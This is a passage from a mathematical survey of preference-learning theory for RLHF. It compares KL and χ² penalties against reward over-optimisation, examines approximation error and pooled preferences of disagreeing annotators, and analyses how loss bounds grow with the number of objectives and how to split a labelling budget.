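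Wu and colleagues leave open whether their method needs an exponential factor. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a reason to think that every method for fixed data needs one. They construct problems in which the best penalised policy is close to uniform but the reference policy almost always gives the same response, so comparisons rarely involve the other responses. When $n$ is large, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\hat\pi)$ is at least of order $e^{B/\beta}/n$ for any method that uses only comparisons between responses from the reference policy. This is not strictly a lower bound on the loss, because the loss identity contains the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*_\beta)$, but the two nearly agree when the policies are close.

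The number of objectives affects the exponential factor only through the scale of the combined reward. If each $r_i$ lies between 0 and $B$ and the weights add up to 1, then $r_w$ lies between 0 and $B$, and the factor is at most $e^{B/\beta}$ for any $m$. An unweighted sum can be as large as $mB$, so its factor can reach $e^{mB/\beta}$. With five objectives, $B=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the factor can reach about 22,000 for the unweighted sum, compared with at most about 7.4 for the weighted one.

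Summing $m$ rewards with a penalty weight of $\beta$ gives the same policy as averaging them with a weight of $\beta/m$. A developer who adds objectives to a sum without raising $\beta$ therefore weakens the penalty, and multiplying $\beta$ by $m$ undoes this. The factor $e^B$ from the Bradley–Terry model does not grow with $m$ in either case, provided the developer fits each reward to its own comparisons.

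### Why a KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. They think that the preference comparisons often contain enough information to learn a good policy, but that the usual methods use it badly.

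The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in a million times. At $\beta = 0.05$, a policy that always gives this response pays a penalty of only $0.05\times\log(10^6) \approx 0.69$. If the reward model overrates the response by 1, the penalty is too small to offset the error. The $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

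grows with the density ratio itself. With the same $\beta$, the $\chi^2$ penalty for always giving the rare response is about 25,000.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a single prompt.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

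If both responses in each of $n$ comparisons come from the reference policy, there is a probability of about 0.14 that responses 1 and 2 never appear. In that case, the true and learned rewards explain the data equally well, so the estimate may be the wrong one. The learner cannot find response 1 from these data, but it should be able to do nearly as well as response 0, which appears throughout them.

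With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the KL-penalised policy almost always gives response 2 and loses 0.5 relative to response 0. A policy trained with both a KL and a $\chi^2$ penalty at the same $\beta$ gives response 2 only 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL-penalised policy's loss stays above a constant whenever $\beta \le 1/(2\log n)$, a threshold of 0.054 for this $n$.

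A larger $\beta$ avoids the problem in this example. With $\beta = 1/\log n \approx 0.11$, the KL-penalised policy loses only about 0.01, so the example alone does not show that every choice of $\beta$ fails. Huang and colleagues refer to a more elaborate construction in their appendix for that claim.

### The χ² penalty

The $\chi^2$ divergence is a natural penalty because it measures how much a policy can magnify the error in the data. Let $A_\pi$ be the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, which equals $1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the root-mean-square reward error under the reference policy is $\epsilon_0$, the average absolute error under $\pi$ is at most $\epsilon_0\sqrt{A_\pi}$. A penalty proportional to $A_\pi$, with strength $\beta$, grows faster than this bound, so the learner can gain at most about $\epsilon_0^2/\beta$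 from overrated responses. The penalty therefore acts as a form of pessimism without requiring a search through all plausible rewards.

Huang and colleagues build a $\chi^2$ penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}$ to write the Bradley–Terry likelihood in terms of the policy, and maximises that likelihood directly. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the density ratio. This corresponds to adding a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty is kept because a $\chi^2$ penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, and the reward can then no longer be written in terms of the policy. With the combined penalty, the best policy's density ratio is at most of order $1+B/\beta$.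 For $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ this is 11, compared with 22,000 for the KL penalty alone.

Their main theorem bounds the loss in plain reward, without any penalty. For comparisons between responses from the reference policy, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every policy $\pi$,

$$J_w(\pi)-J_w(\hat\pi) \le c\left(V e^{2B}\sqrt{\frac{A_\pi\,\ell}{n}} + \beta A_\pi + \frac{V^2e^{4B}\,\ell}{\beta n}\right), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

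The policy class $\Pi$ must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and $V$ bounds the reward gaps that its policies imply. The three terms are the estimation error for $\pi$, the bias from the penalty, and the error from over-optimisation. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{A_\pi n}$ makes the total of order $\sqrt{A_\pi/n}$, but this requires knowing $A_\pi$ for the policy one wants to match. Without it, a developer can set $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and obtain a bound of order $A_\pi/\sqrt n$.

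Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a summarisation task with a language model of about one billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to measure how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
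| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the standard errors. DPO deteriorates badly with a smaller $\beta$, while χPO does not. But χPO applies a second penalty, so the two methods are not equally constrained at the same $\beta$. They differ little when each is at its best setting. The results therefore support χPO mainly as protection against a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training.

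### A fixed β and a shrinking β

The fast rates for KL penalties seem to contradict this criticism, but they concern a different loss. If the developer keeps $\beta$ fixed and judges the policy by the penalised objective, $e^{B/\beta}$ is a constant and the loss shrinks like $1/n$. Huang and colleagues judge the policy by reward alone, so the penalty itself causes a loss, and $\beta$ has to shrink as the data grow. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the two losses are related by

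$$J_w(\pi) - J_w(\hat\pi) \le \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \big[J_{w,\beta}(\pi^*_\beta) - J_{w,\beta}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The bound on the last bracket is of order $e^{B/\beta}/(\beta n)$ when the data come from the reference policy. This bound goes to zero only if $\beta$ falls no faster than about $B/\log n$, so the first term falls only like $1/\log n$. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons then halves the first term, whereas it would reduce a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ by a factor of 100.

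The appropriate loss depends on the purpose of the penalty. A developer may value closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example because that policy writes fluently and the reward models do not measure fluency. The penalised objective then describes what the developer wants, and the $1/n$ rate is relevant. If the penalty is only a safeguard against reward errors, the loss in plain reward matters instead.

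For fixed $\beta$, the $\chi^2$ penalty also avoids the factor $e^{B/\beta}$. The same derivation as for the KL penalty bounds the loss in the $\chi^2$-penalised objective by $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta)/(2\beta)$. The variance is taken under the reference policy, so data from that policy need no further coverage condition. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds of order $1/(\beta\tau)$, without a coverage coefficient, for a general class of strongly convex penalties.

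A fixed KL penalty also helps when preferences fit no reward function, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is then a policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, data that cover such a policy are not enough. Even with a density ratio of at most 2 and only two possible preference models, every method falls short by a constant amount under one of them, however many comparisons it has. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the KL-penalised version of this goal, the plain estimate's error shrinks at a rate of $1/n$ if the data cover the reference policy. The penalty makes this possible by keeping the opposing policy close to the reference policy too. But the constant in their theorem grows like $e^{8/\beta}$.

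## Errors that more data do not remove

Approximation error adds a constant to the bound on the loss, however many comparisons the developer collects. It can arise because the reward class is too small, because one reward has to represent people who disagree or objectives that conflict, or because annotators' answers do not follow the assumed model.

### Where the constant enters

With unlimited data, the maximum likelihood estimate is the reward whose predicted label probabilities are closest to the true ones on the pairs that annotators compare. Let $\mathcal G_i$ be the class of rewards for objective $i$, $P_i^*$ the true distribution of the label for a pair, and $P_g$ the distribution that the Bradley–Terry model gives under a reward $g$. The limit of the fit is

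$$\bar r_i = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i^*\,\|\,P_g\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the pairs in the data. The approximation error $\bar r_i - r_i$ therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the class.

Let $\varepsilon_i^{\text{est}}(n)$ be the largest value of $|\hat r_i-\bar r_i|$ and $\varepsilon_i^{\text{app}}$ the largest value of $|\bar r_i-r_i|$. The weighted bound on the loss then splits into two parts:

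$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{est}}(n) + 2\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{app}}.$$

Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the approximation errors are 0.02 and 0.3, and both estimation errors are $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per objective. The bound is 0.296 with 100 comparisons per objective, 0.116 with 10,000 and 0.098 with a million, and it never falls below 0.096 however large $n$ is.

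The bound for pessimism gains the same constant term. With enough data, the set of plausible rewards shrinks around $\bar r_i$ and excludes the true reward, so the guaranteed value of a policy can exceed its true value. A KL penalty changes the constant to $\big(\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i^{\text{app}}\big)^2/(2\beta)$, which in this example is 0.0023 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.115 for $\beta=0.01$. For $\beta=0.01$, the linear bound of 0.096 is tighter.

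### A reward class that excludes the truth

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare ordinary reward learning with DPO when the true reward lies outside the assumed class. Rewards are linear in $d$ features, and policies are loglinear in $d_\pi$ features, meaning that $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. The authors measure the loss in plain reward. They assume that some linear reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true one for every prompt and response. Without coverage factors and logarithms, their upper bounds (Theorems 6.1 and 6.2) are of the form

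$$\text{reward learning:}\quad \beta K + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{app}},$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta K + \frac{d_\pi}{\beta n} + \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_{\text{app}},\; c\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\Big\}.$$

Here $K$ is the divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference policy, $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best penalised policy, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is its best loglinear fit. If $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the divergences stay bounded, every term in the DPO bound shrinks at that rate, but the bound for reward learning still has a constant term. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO benefits from bypassing the reward model.

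This conclusion depends on giving DPO the richer class. The theorems assume that $\pi^*_\beta$ is loglinear, so $\pi_{\theta^*}=\pi^*_\beta$ and DPO has no approximation error. But the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the reference policy is also loglinear, as the DPO theorem requires, the true reward is linear in the policy's features. A reward model with those features could represent it too, and the constant term would disappear from the bound for reward learning. In both cases, using the richer class requires estimating more parameters.

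If $\pi^*_\beta$ is not loglinear, the divergence in the DPO bound can grow without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. By the previous section's identity, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*_\beta)$ is the penalised loss of $\pi_{\theta^*}$, so assuming that this product vanishes means assuming that the policy class contains nearly optimal policies. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two responses, each response has a reward of 1 on a different prompt and 0 on the other, and the policy's features do not distinguish the prompts. With a uniform reference policy, the best policy in the class is uniform. Its penalised loss is 0.43 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\beta=0.01$, and it approaches 0.5 as $\beta$ goes to zero.

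The bound for reward learning has a different weakness. Nika and colleagues define $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ by the best linear approximation, but the maximum likelihood estimate need not converge to it. In the following example, annotators compare responses 2 and 4 each with response 1, but never see response 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | A close linear approximation | Limit of the fit |
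|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The linear reward with parameters (0.4, 0.8) is within 0.05 of the true reward everywhere, so $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is at most 0.1. But the fit converges to (0.9, 0.8), because these parameters predict every comparison in the data perfectly. With a small $\beta$, the learner almost always gives response 3 and loses about 0.4. The theorem's bound is guaranteed to hold with its stated constant only if $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ measures the error of the reward that the fit converges to. Poor coverage can make this error much larger than that of the best approximation, and the difference cannot be detected from the comparisons in the data.

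Collecting separate labels for each objective does not enlarge the reward class. It can even require more of the class, which must then contain the reward for every objective rather than only their weighted sum. Separate labels do let a developer check how well each reward model predicts new comparisons on its own objective, and add features to the one that predicts badly.

### A constant that a better proof removes

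An error term that remains with infinite data can come from the proof technique rather than from approximation error. The bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the parameter error has such a term when rewards are non-linear. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this term is proportional to a bound on the reward's second derivative with respect to the parameters, so it is absent for linear rewards. Both papers assume that the true reward belongs to the model class, which rules out approximation error, and Chen and colleagues remove the term.

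In their Theorem 1, the parameter error in the norm given by the data is at most

$$\frac{a_1-\sqrt{a_1^2-4a_0a_2}}{2a_2},$$

where $a_0$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, $a_1$ depends mainly on the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and $a_2$ grows with the curvature. For small $a_0$ this is close to $a_0/a_1$, so it vanishes as $n$ grows. With $a_1=a_2=1$, for example, the bound is 0.113 when $a_0=0.1$ and 0.0101 when $a_0=0.01$, which takes 100 times as many comparisons.

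The expression is the smaller root of a quadratic. To rule out errors beyond the larger root, the proof requires the permitted parameters to lie in a sufficiently small ball, which must be smaller when the curvature is greater. The theorem also requires the comparisons to provide information about every parameter, meaning that the covariance matrix of the differences between reward gradients must have a positive smallest eigenvalue at the true parameters.

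The eigenvalue can be non-zero only if there are at least as many comparisons as parameters. Large neural networks also usually have some directions in which changing the parameters changes no output, and this makes the eigenvalue zero however much data there is. The theorem shows that non-linearity alone does not cause a permanent error, but its conditions are unlikely to hold for a full language model.

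### One reward for people who disagree

Pooling labels from people or objectives that disagree produces an approximation error even when the reward class is rich. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds for this case. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the labels and prefers one response to another with probability $p_u$, the pooled labels follow the average $p^*=\sum_u \eta_u p_u$, so a single reward is fitted to it.

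Their bound depends on how distinctive a group is. Let $\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)$ be the total variation distance between two groups' preferences, which for a single pair of responses is the difference in their probabilities of preferring the first. For a chosen comparison group $j$, define

$$t_u = \mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j) - \max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j),$$

and suppose that it is positive. The pooled preferences are an average, so their distance from group $j$ is at most the average of the groups' distances. The triangle inequality then gives

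$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p^*) \ge \mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\mathrm{TV}(p^*,p_j) \ge (1-\eta_u)\,t_u.$$

The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so a difference in preferences requires a difference in rewards. If feature vectors have length at most $L$, the parameters $\bar\theta$ of the pooled reward and $\theta_u$ of the group's own reward satisfy (Lemma 3.2)

$$\lVert\bar\theta-\theta_u\rVert \ge \frac{t_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{4L}.$$

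The sample size does not appear in the bound because the lemma assumes unlimited data. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators preferred the first response by 1 and 20% preferred the second by 5, and the pooled gap was +0.35. If the two responses have features of ½ and −½, the lemma gives lower bounds on the mismatch of 0.29 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. The actual mismatches are 5.35 and 0.65, so the bounds correctly rank the minority's mismatch as larger but are very loose. The bound can also be uninformative. If three groups are equally far from one another, $t_u$ is zero for all of them, although pooling still misrepresents each group.

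Theorem 3.3 extends the result to policies. The alignment gap of group $u$ is the amount of KL-penalised value that the group loses when the developer trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own reward. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{t_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{L^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and $L_\pi$ is a further constant. The proof sketch by Chakraborty and colleagues does not lead to this expression. It bounds the gap by the square of the reward difference, so $t_u(1-\eta_u)$ should also be squared, which makes the bound weaker when the groups differ little.

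A simple case confirms that the square is needed. Suppose two equally large groups have reward gaps of $+g$ and $-g$ between two responses, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=0.5$. The pooled reward is the same for both responses, and each group loses 0.0025 when $g=0.1$ and 0.000025 when $g=0.01$. The loss falls by a factor of 100, while $t_u$ falls by a factor of 10. With the other constants fixed, the printed inequality therefore fails for small enough $g$.

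The alignment gap also includes losses that pooling does not cause. In the 80–20 example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the gap is about 3.0 for the minority and 0.08 for the majority. A policy trained on the correct average of the two rewards would still leave the minority with a gap of 1.7, because one policy cannot suit both groups. Measured by the average reward, the loss from pooling is only 0.07. The theorem is therefore mainly about the limits of using a single policy for people who disagree.

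Chakraborty and colleagues also experimented with film reviews from IMDB. The majority preferred positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority preferred concise reviews and didn't care about sentiment. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored conciseness. The two preferences were compatible, since a short positive review would have satisfied everyone. They propose inferring a separate reward for each group and maximising the reward of the worst-off group.

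### The three-option example and noisy labels

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) give an earlier version of the A, B and C example in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. Half of the population assigns rewards of 1 to A, $1-\epsilon$ to C and 0 to B. The other half assigns 1 to B, $1-\epsilon$ to C and 0 to A. Everyone therefore likes C almost as much as their favourite. Zhong and colleagues argue that pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three options, so the learner picks among them at random and earns less than 2/3 on average. They write that a learner with separate rewards could recommend only B and earn $1-\epsilon$, but B must be a slip for C, because B is worth ½ on average.

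The argument holds only if labels are noiseless, meaning that everyone always picks the option they prefer. Each pair then splits 50–50, as stated in the paper. But the labels in the paper follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which people often choose the worse of two nearly equal options. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the first half of the population is almost indifferent between A and C and picks A about half the time. The other half prefers C by nearly 1 and picks A only 27% of the time. A therefore beats C in about 38% of the pooled comparisons, and by symmetry so does B. The pooled fit ranks C first by 0.47, which is close to its true average lead of 0.5.

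More generally, A beats C less than half the time whenever $\epsilon<½$, which is exactly when C has the highest average reward. At $\epsilon=½$ all three options tie, as in the earlier example.

The pooled fit does well here because the noise reveals how strongly people feel. Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging reward gaps. If $z$ is the gap for a randomly chosen annotator, the pooled gap is approximately

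$$\mathbb{E}[z] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]^3-\mathbb{E}[z^3]}{12}$$

when gaps are no larger than about 1. For A and C with $\epsilon$ near zero, the formula gives −0.47, compared with an average gap of −0.5.

The paper's conclusion is nearly correct when the reward gaps are large. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and all rewards multiplied by 50, people rarely make mistakes even about A and C. A then beats C 49.7% of the time, and C's fitted lead is only 0.013, although its true average lead is 20. Pooling is therefore most harmful when at least some people have strong preferences, as in the 80–20 example.

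Separate labels remove the disagreement between objectives, or between groups if the developer records who supplied each label. They also let the developer choose the weights. A pooled fit weights each objective by its share of the labels, so if 90% of the comparisons concern helpfulness, the fit mostly reflects helpfulness even when the developer wants equal weights. Disagreement within an objective remains, because two annotators may both judge harmlessness and still have different ideas of what is harmful.

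### Annotators who cannot choose

An annotator may be unable to choose between a response that is more helpful and one that is safer. If the interface forces a choice, the annotator may pick at random, and the pair looks like a tie. For example, if one response is better by 5 on helpfulness and worse by 3 on harmlessness, the gap is 1 when each objective has weight 1/2, but random choices lead to a fitted gap of 0. A common alternative is to discard such pairs, which leaves the data without comparisons where the objectives conflict.

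Drago and colleagues instead let annotators give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Let $\delta$ be the vector of reward gaps on the $m$ objectives. Drago and colleagues call a model of the answers compliant if its most probable answer is

- a clear preference when one option is far better on every objective,
- "equally good" when all gaps are zero,
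- "incomparable" when each option is far better on some objective.

Proposition 2.1 gives the exact form of the earlier non-convexity result. With two or more objectives, no compliant model makes the negative log-likelihood of every answer convex in $\delta$. The proof is by contradiction and uses the line of gaps $(x,-x)$ for two objectives. "Incomparable" is the most probable of the four answers at both ends of this line, so its probability there is more than 1/4 and its negative logarithm is bounded. A convex function that is bounded above on a whole line must be constant, so two equally good options would be called incomparable as often as two in extreme conflict. "Equally good" would still have to be the most probable answer in the middle and lose this lead at both ends. Another answer would have to gain probability in its place, but applying the same rule to the remaining answers shows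 that this is impossible.

Drago and colleagues propose a specific model, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$ |
| Equally good | $a$ |
| Incomparable | $\kappa\sqrt m\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+b$ |

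The standard deviation measures how much the gaps differ across objectives, and $\kappa$ is the annotator's sensitivity to conflict. For two objectives with $\kappa=a=0.5$ and $b=0$, an annotator prefers an option that is better by 2 on both objectives with probability 0.73. If the gaps are 4 and −4, the annotator answers "incomparable" with probability 0.82.

The standard deviation does not account for the signs of the gaps, so an option that is better on every objective, but by very different amounts, can count as incomparable. With two or three objectives, a suitable $\kappa$ prevents "incomparable" from becoming the more probable answer in such cases, but with four or more, no $\kappa$ does so while also keeping the model compliant.

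If rewards are linear in $d$ features and the learner fits $N$ comparisons as well as possible, the divergence between the true and learned distributions of answers is of order $m^{3/2}d/\sqrt N$ (Theorem 3.3 of that paper). If annotators do not follow the model, the bound also includes an approximation error, which is the smallest divergence that any parameters could achieve.

The non-vanishing term in their Theorem 3.4 comes instead from optimisation error. The likelihood is not convex, so ordinary training may stop at a local optimum. For any local optimum, the bound increases by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{md}$ times the probability of an "incomparable" answer. The term disappears if annotators never give that answer.

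With two objectives, the learner can avoid this term by solving a finite number of convex problems and taking the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of problems grows polynomially with the number of comparisons, but the exponent grows with the number of features. With 10 features and 1,000 incomparable pairs, there can be more than $10^{21}$ problems. Finding an efficient method for three objectives remains an open problem.

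Even a perfect fit to unlimited data does not fully determine the rewards. The four probabilities depend only on the sum of the gaps and their standard deviation. If we replace every gap $\delta_i$ by twice the average gap minus $\delta_i$, neither quantity changes. With two objectives this only swaps their labels. With three it turns gaps of $(3,0,0)$ into $(-1,2,2)$, so an advantage on the first objective alone becomes a disadvantage there and an advantage on the other two. Infinitely many other transformations leave the probabilities unchanged. The data cannot determine $\kappa$ separately from the size of the conflicts, so the learner has to fix $\kappa$ at some value $\kappa_0$ at least as large as the true one.

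These ambiguities limit how much of the Pareto front the developer can recover (Theorem 3.7). The true and learned rewards have the same optimal policies for equal weights, because the answers determine the sum of the rewards. With two objectives, every policy that is optimal for some weights under the learned rewards is also optimal for some weights under the true ones. If $\kappa_0=\kappa$, the learner recovers every policy that is optimal for some weights under the true rewards. If $\kappa_0$ is twice $\kappa$, it recovers only those that are optimal for true weights between (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

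With three objectives, a policy is certain to be Pareto optimal only if its weights under the learned rewards are within about 0.41 of equal weights. Beyond that distance, another policy may be better on every objective. When $\kappa_0=\kappa$ and all the weight is on one learned objective, it may be better by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. Drago and colleagues say that the guarantees become vacuous with more than three objectives.

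Separate labels for each objective avoid this problem. An annotator who judges only harmlessness does not have to weigh it against helpfulness, the negative log-likelihood for linear rewards is convex again, and it is clear which objective each reward measures. But annotators may still deviate from the Bradley–Terry model on a single objective. Suppose those who judge harmlessness click at random 20% of the time. A true gap of 1.2 then becomes a fitted gap of 0.92, even with unlimited data. If response A is better than response B by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 1.2 on harmlessness, and the helpfulness labels follow the model, the equally weighted difference between A and B changes from −0.1 to +0.04. The learner then wrongly picks A, with a regret of 0.1.

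## How the bounds grow with the number of objectives

As objectives are added to a weighted sum, the bound on the loss can stay almost unchanged or grow faster than the number of objectives. The growth depends on whether each new objective has its own comparisons or a fixed number of comparisons is split among all the objectives, and on whether the weights still add up to 1.

### Comparisons per objective and comparisons in total

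Suppose a developer has $n$ comparisons for each of $m$ objectives, fits a linear reward to each set, and chooses a policy by pessimism. The bound for one objective, $2\varepsilon_n\Lambda(\pi^*)$, becomes

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\varepsilon_n\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\Lambda_i(\pi^*),$$

where $\Lambda_i(\pi^*)$ is the feature-space coefficient of the best policy in the data for objective $i$. The bound requires all $m$ confidence sets to contain the true parameters at the same time. If each set fails with probability at most $\delta/m$, they all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the error for each objective becomes

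$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If the weights add up to 1 and the coverage is equally good for every objective, the bound depends on $m$ only through the logarithm. With $d=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from one objective to 1,000 raises the bound by about 3%.

If the developer adds up the rewards, every weight is 1 and the bound is $m$ times as large. This is mostly a change of units, because the values of the policies can also be $m$ times as large. With four objectives, for example, a loss of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4 is no worse than a loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

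If the developer splits a fixed labelling budget of $N$ comparisons equally among $m$ objectives, each objective gets $n=N/m$ of them, and the leading term $\sqrt{d/n}$ becomes $\sqrt{md/N}$. For fixed $N$ and $d$, this term grows as $\sqrt{m}$. The table gives its value for $d=100$, leaving out constants, coverage and the logarithm.

| Comparisons | Weights | Leading term | One objective | Four objectives |
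|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per objective | add up to 1 | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 per objective | all equal to 1 | $m\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40,000 in total | add up to 1 | $\sqrt{md/N}$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 in total | all equal to 1 | $m\sqrt{md/N}$ | 0.05 | 0.4 |

With a KL penalty, the bound on the penalised loss depends on the square of the error, so splitting a fixed total across the $m$ objectives multiplies the bound by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. In both cases, if the weights add up to 1, the total must grow in proportion to $m$ to keep the bound unchanged.

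Which rows are relevant depends on the cost of labelling. If an annotator reads two responses once and then judges them on every objective, the extra labels may be cheap enough that the developer can afford nearly the same $n$ for each objective. If each objective needs its own prompts or specialists, the natural limit is on the total number of labels across objectives.

### Errors that cancel

The factor $\sqrt m$ allows for the errors in all the reward models pushing a policy's value in the same direction. But if the label noise is independent across objectives, these errors partly cancel. Take a policy chosen before anyone sees the data, and let $s/\sqrt n$ be the standard error of its estimated value on each objective, relative to some baseline. The standard error of its weighted value is then

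$$s\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{m\sum_i w_i^2}{N}}.$$

With equal weights, $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1/m$ and the standard error is $s/\sqrt N$, the same as for one objective with all the data. Suppose two responses are nearly tied on four objectives. With 10,000 direct comparisons on each objective, each estimated gap has a standard error of 0.02 and their average has a standard error of 0.01, the same as for a single objective with 40,000 comparisons. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a standard error of 0.014.

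However, the learner chooses its policy after estimating the values. It picks a policy with a high estimated value, and so favours policies whose errors add up. How much the errors still cancel depends on the features. Xiong and Singh let each objective have its own feature vector $\phi_i$. If these vectors are unrelated, the errors of all $m$ models may raise the estimated value of the same policy, and the factor $\sqrt m$ remains.

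If all objectives use the same features, the weighted reward has a single parameter vector, $\theta_w=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$, and only the error in this vector matters. If annotators also compare the same kinds of responses for every objective, this error is of order $\sqrt{d\sum_i w_i^2/n}$ in large samples, which is $\sqrt{d/N}$ for equal weights. In the example with 40,000 comparisons, the leading term for four objectives falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so the $\sqrt m$ bound is too large by a factor of 2.

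Errors with a common cause do not cancel in this way. If the same annotators judge every objective and a fluent style sways all their answers, the models share a bias that averaging does not remove. Random errors also cancel less when they are correlated. If four errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has 79% of the standard deviation of a single error, compared with 50% if they are independent.

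### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer who knows the weights can improve on an equal split. Let $n_i$ be the number of comparisons for objective $i$ and write $C_i$ for the coverage coefficient $\Lambda_i(\pi^*)$. The leading part of the bound is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{w_iC_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{i=1}^m n_i = N.$$

At the best split, one more comparison must reduce the bound by the same amount whichever objective receives it. This amount is $w_iC_i/(2n_i^{3/2})$, and making it equal for all objectives gives

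$$n_i = N\,\frac{(w_iC_i)^{2/3}}{\sum_j (w_jC_j)^{2/3}}.$$

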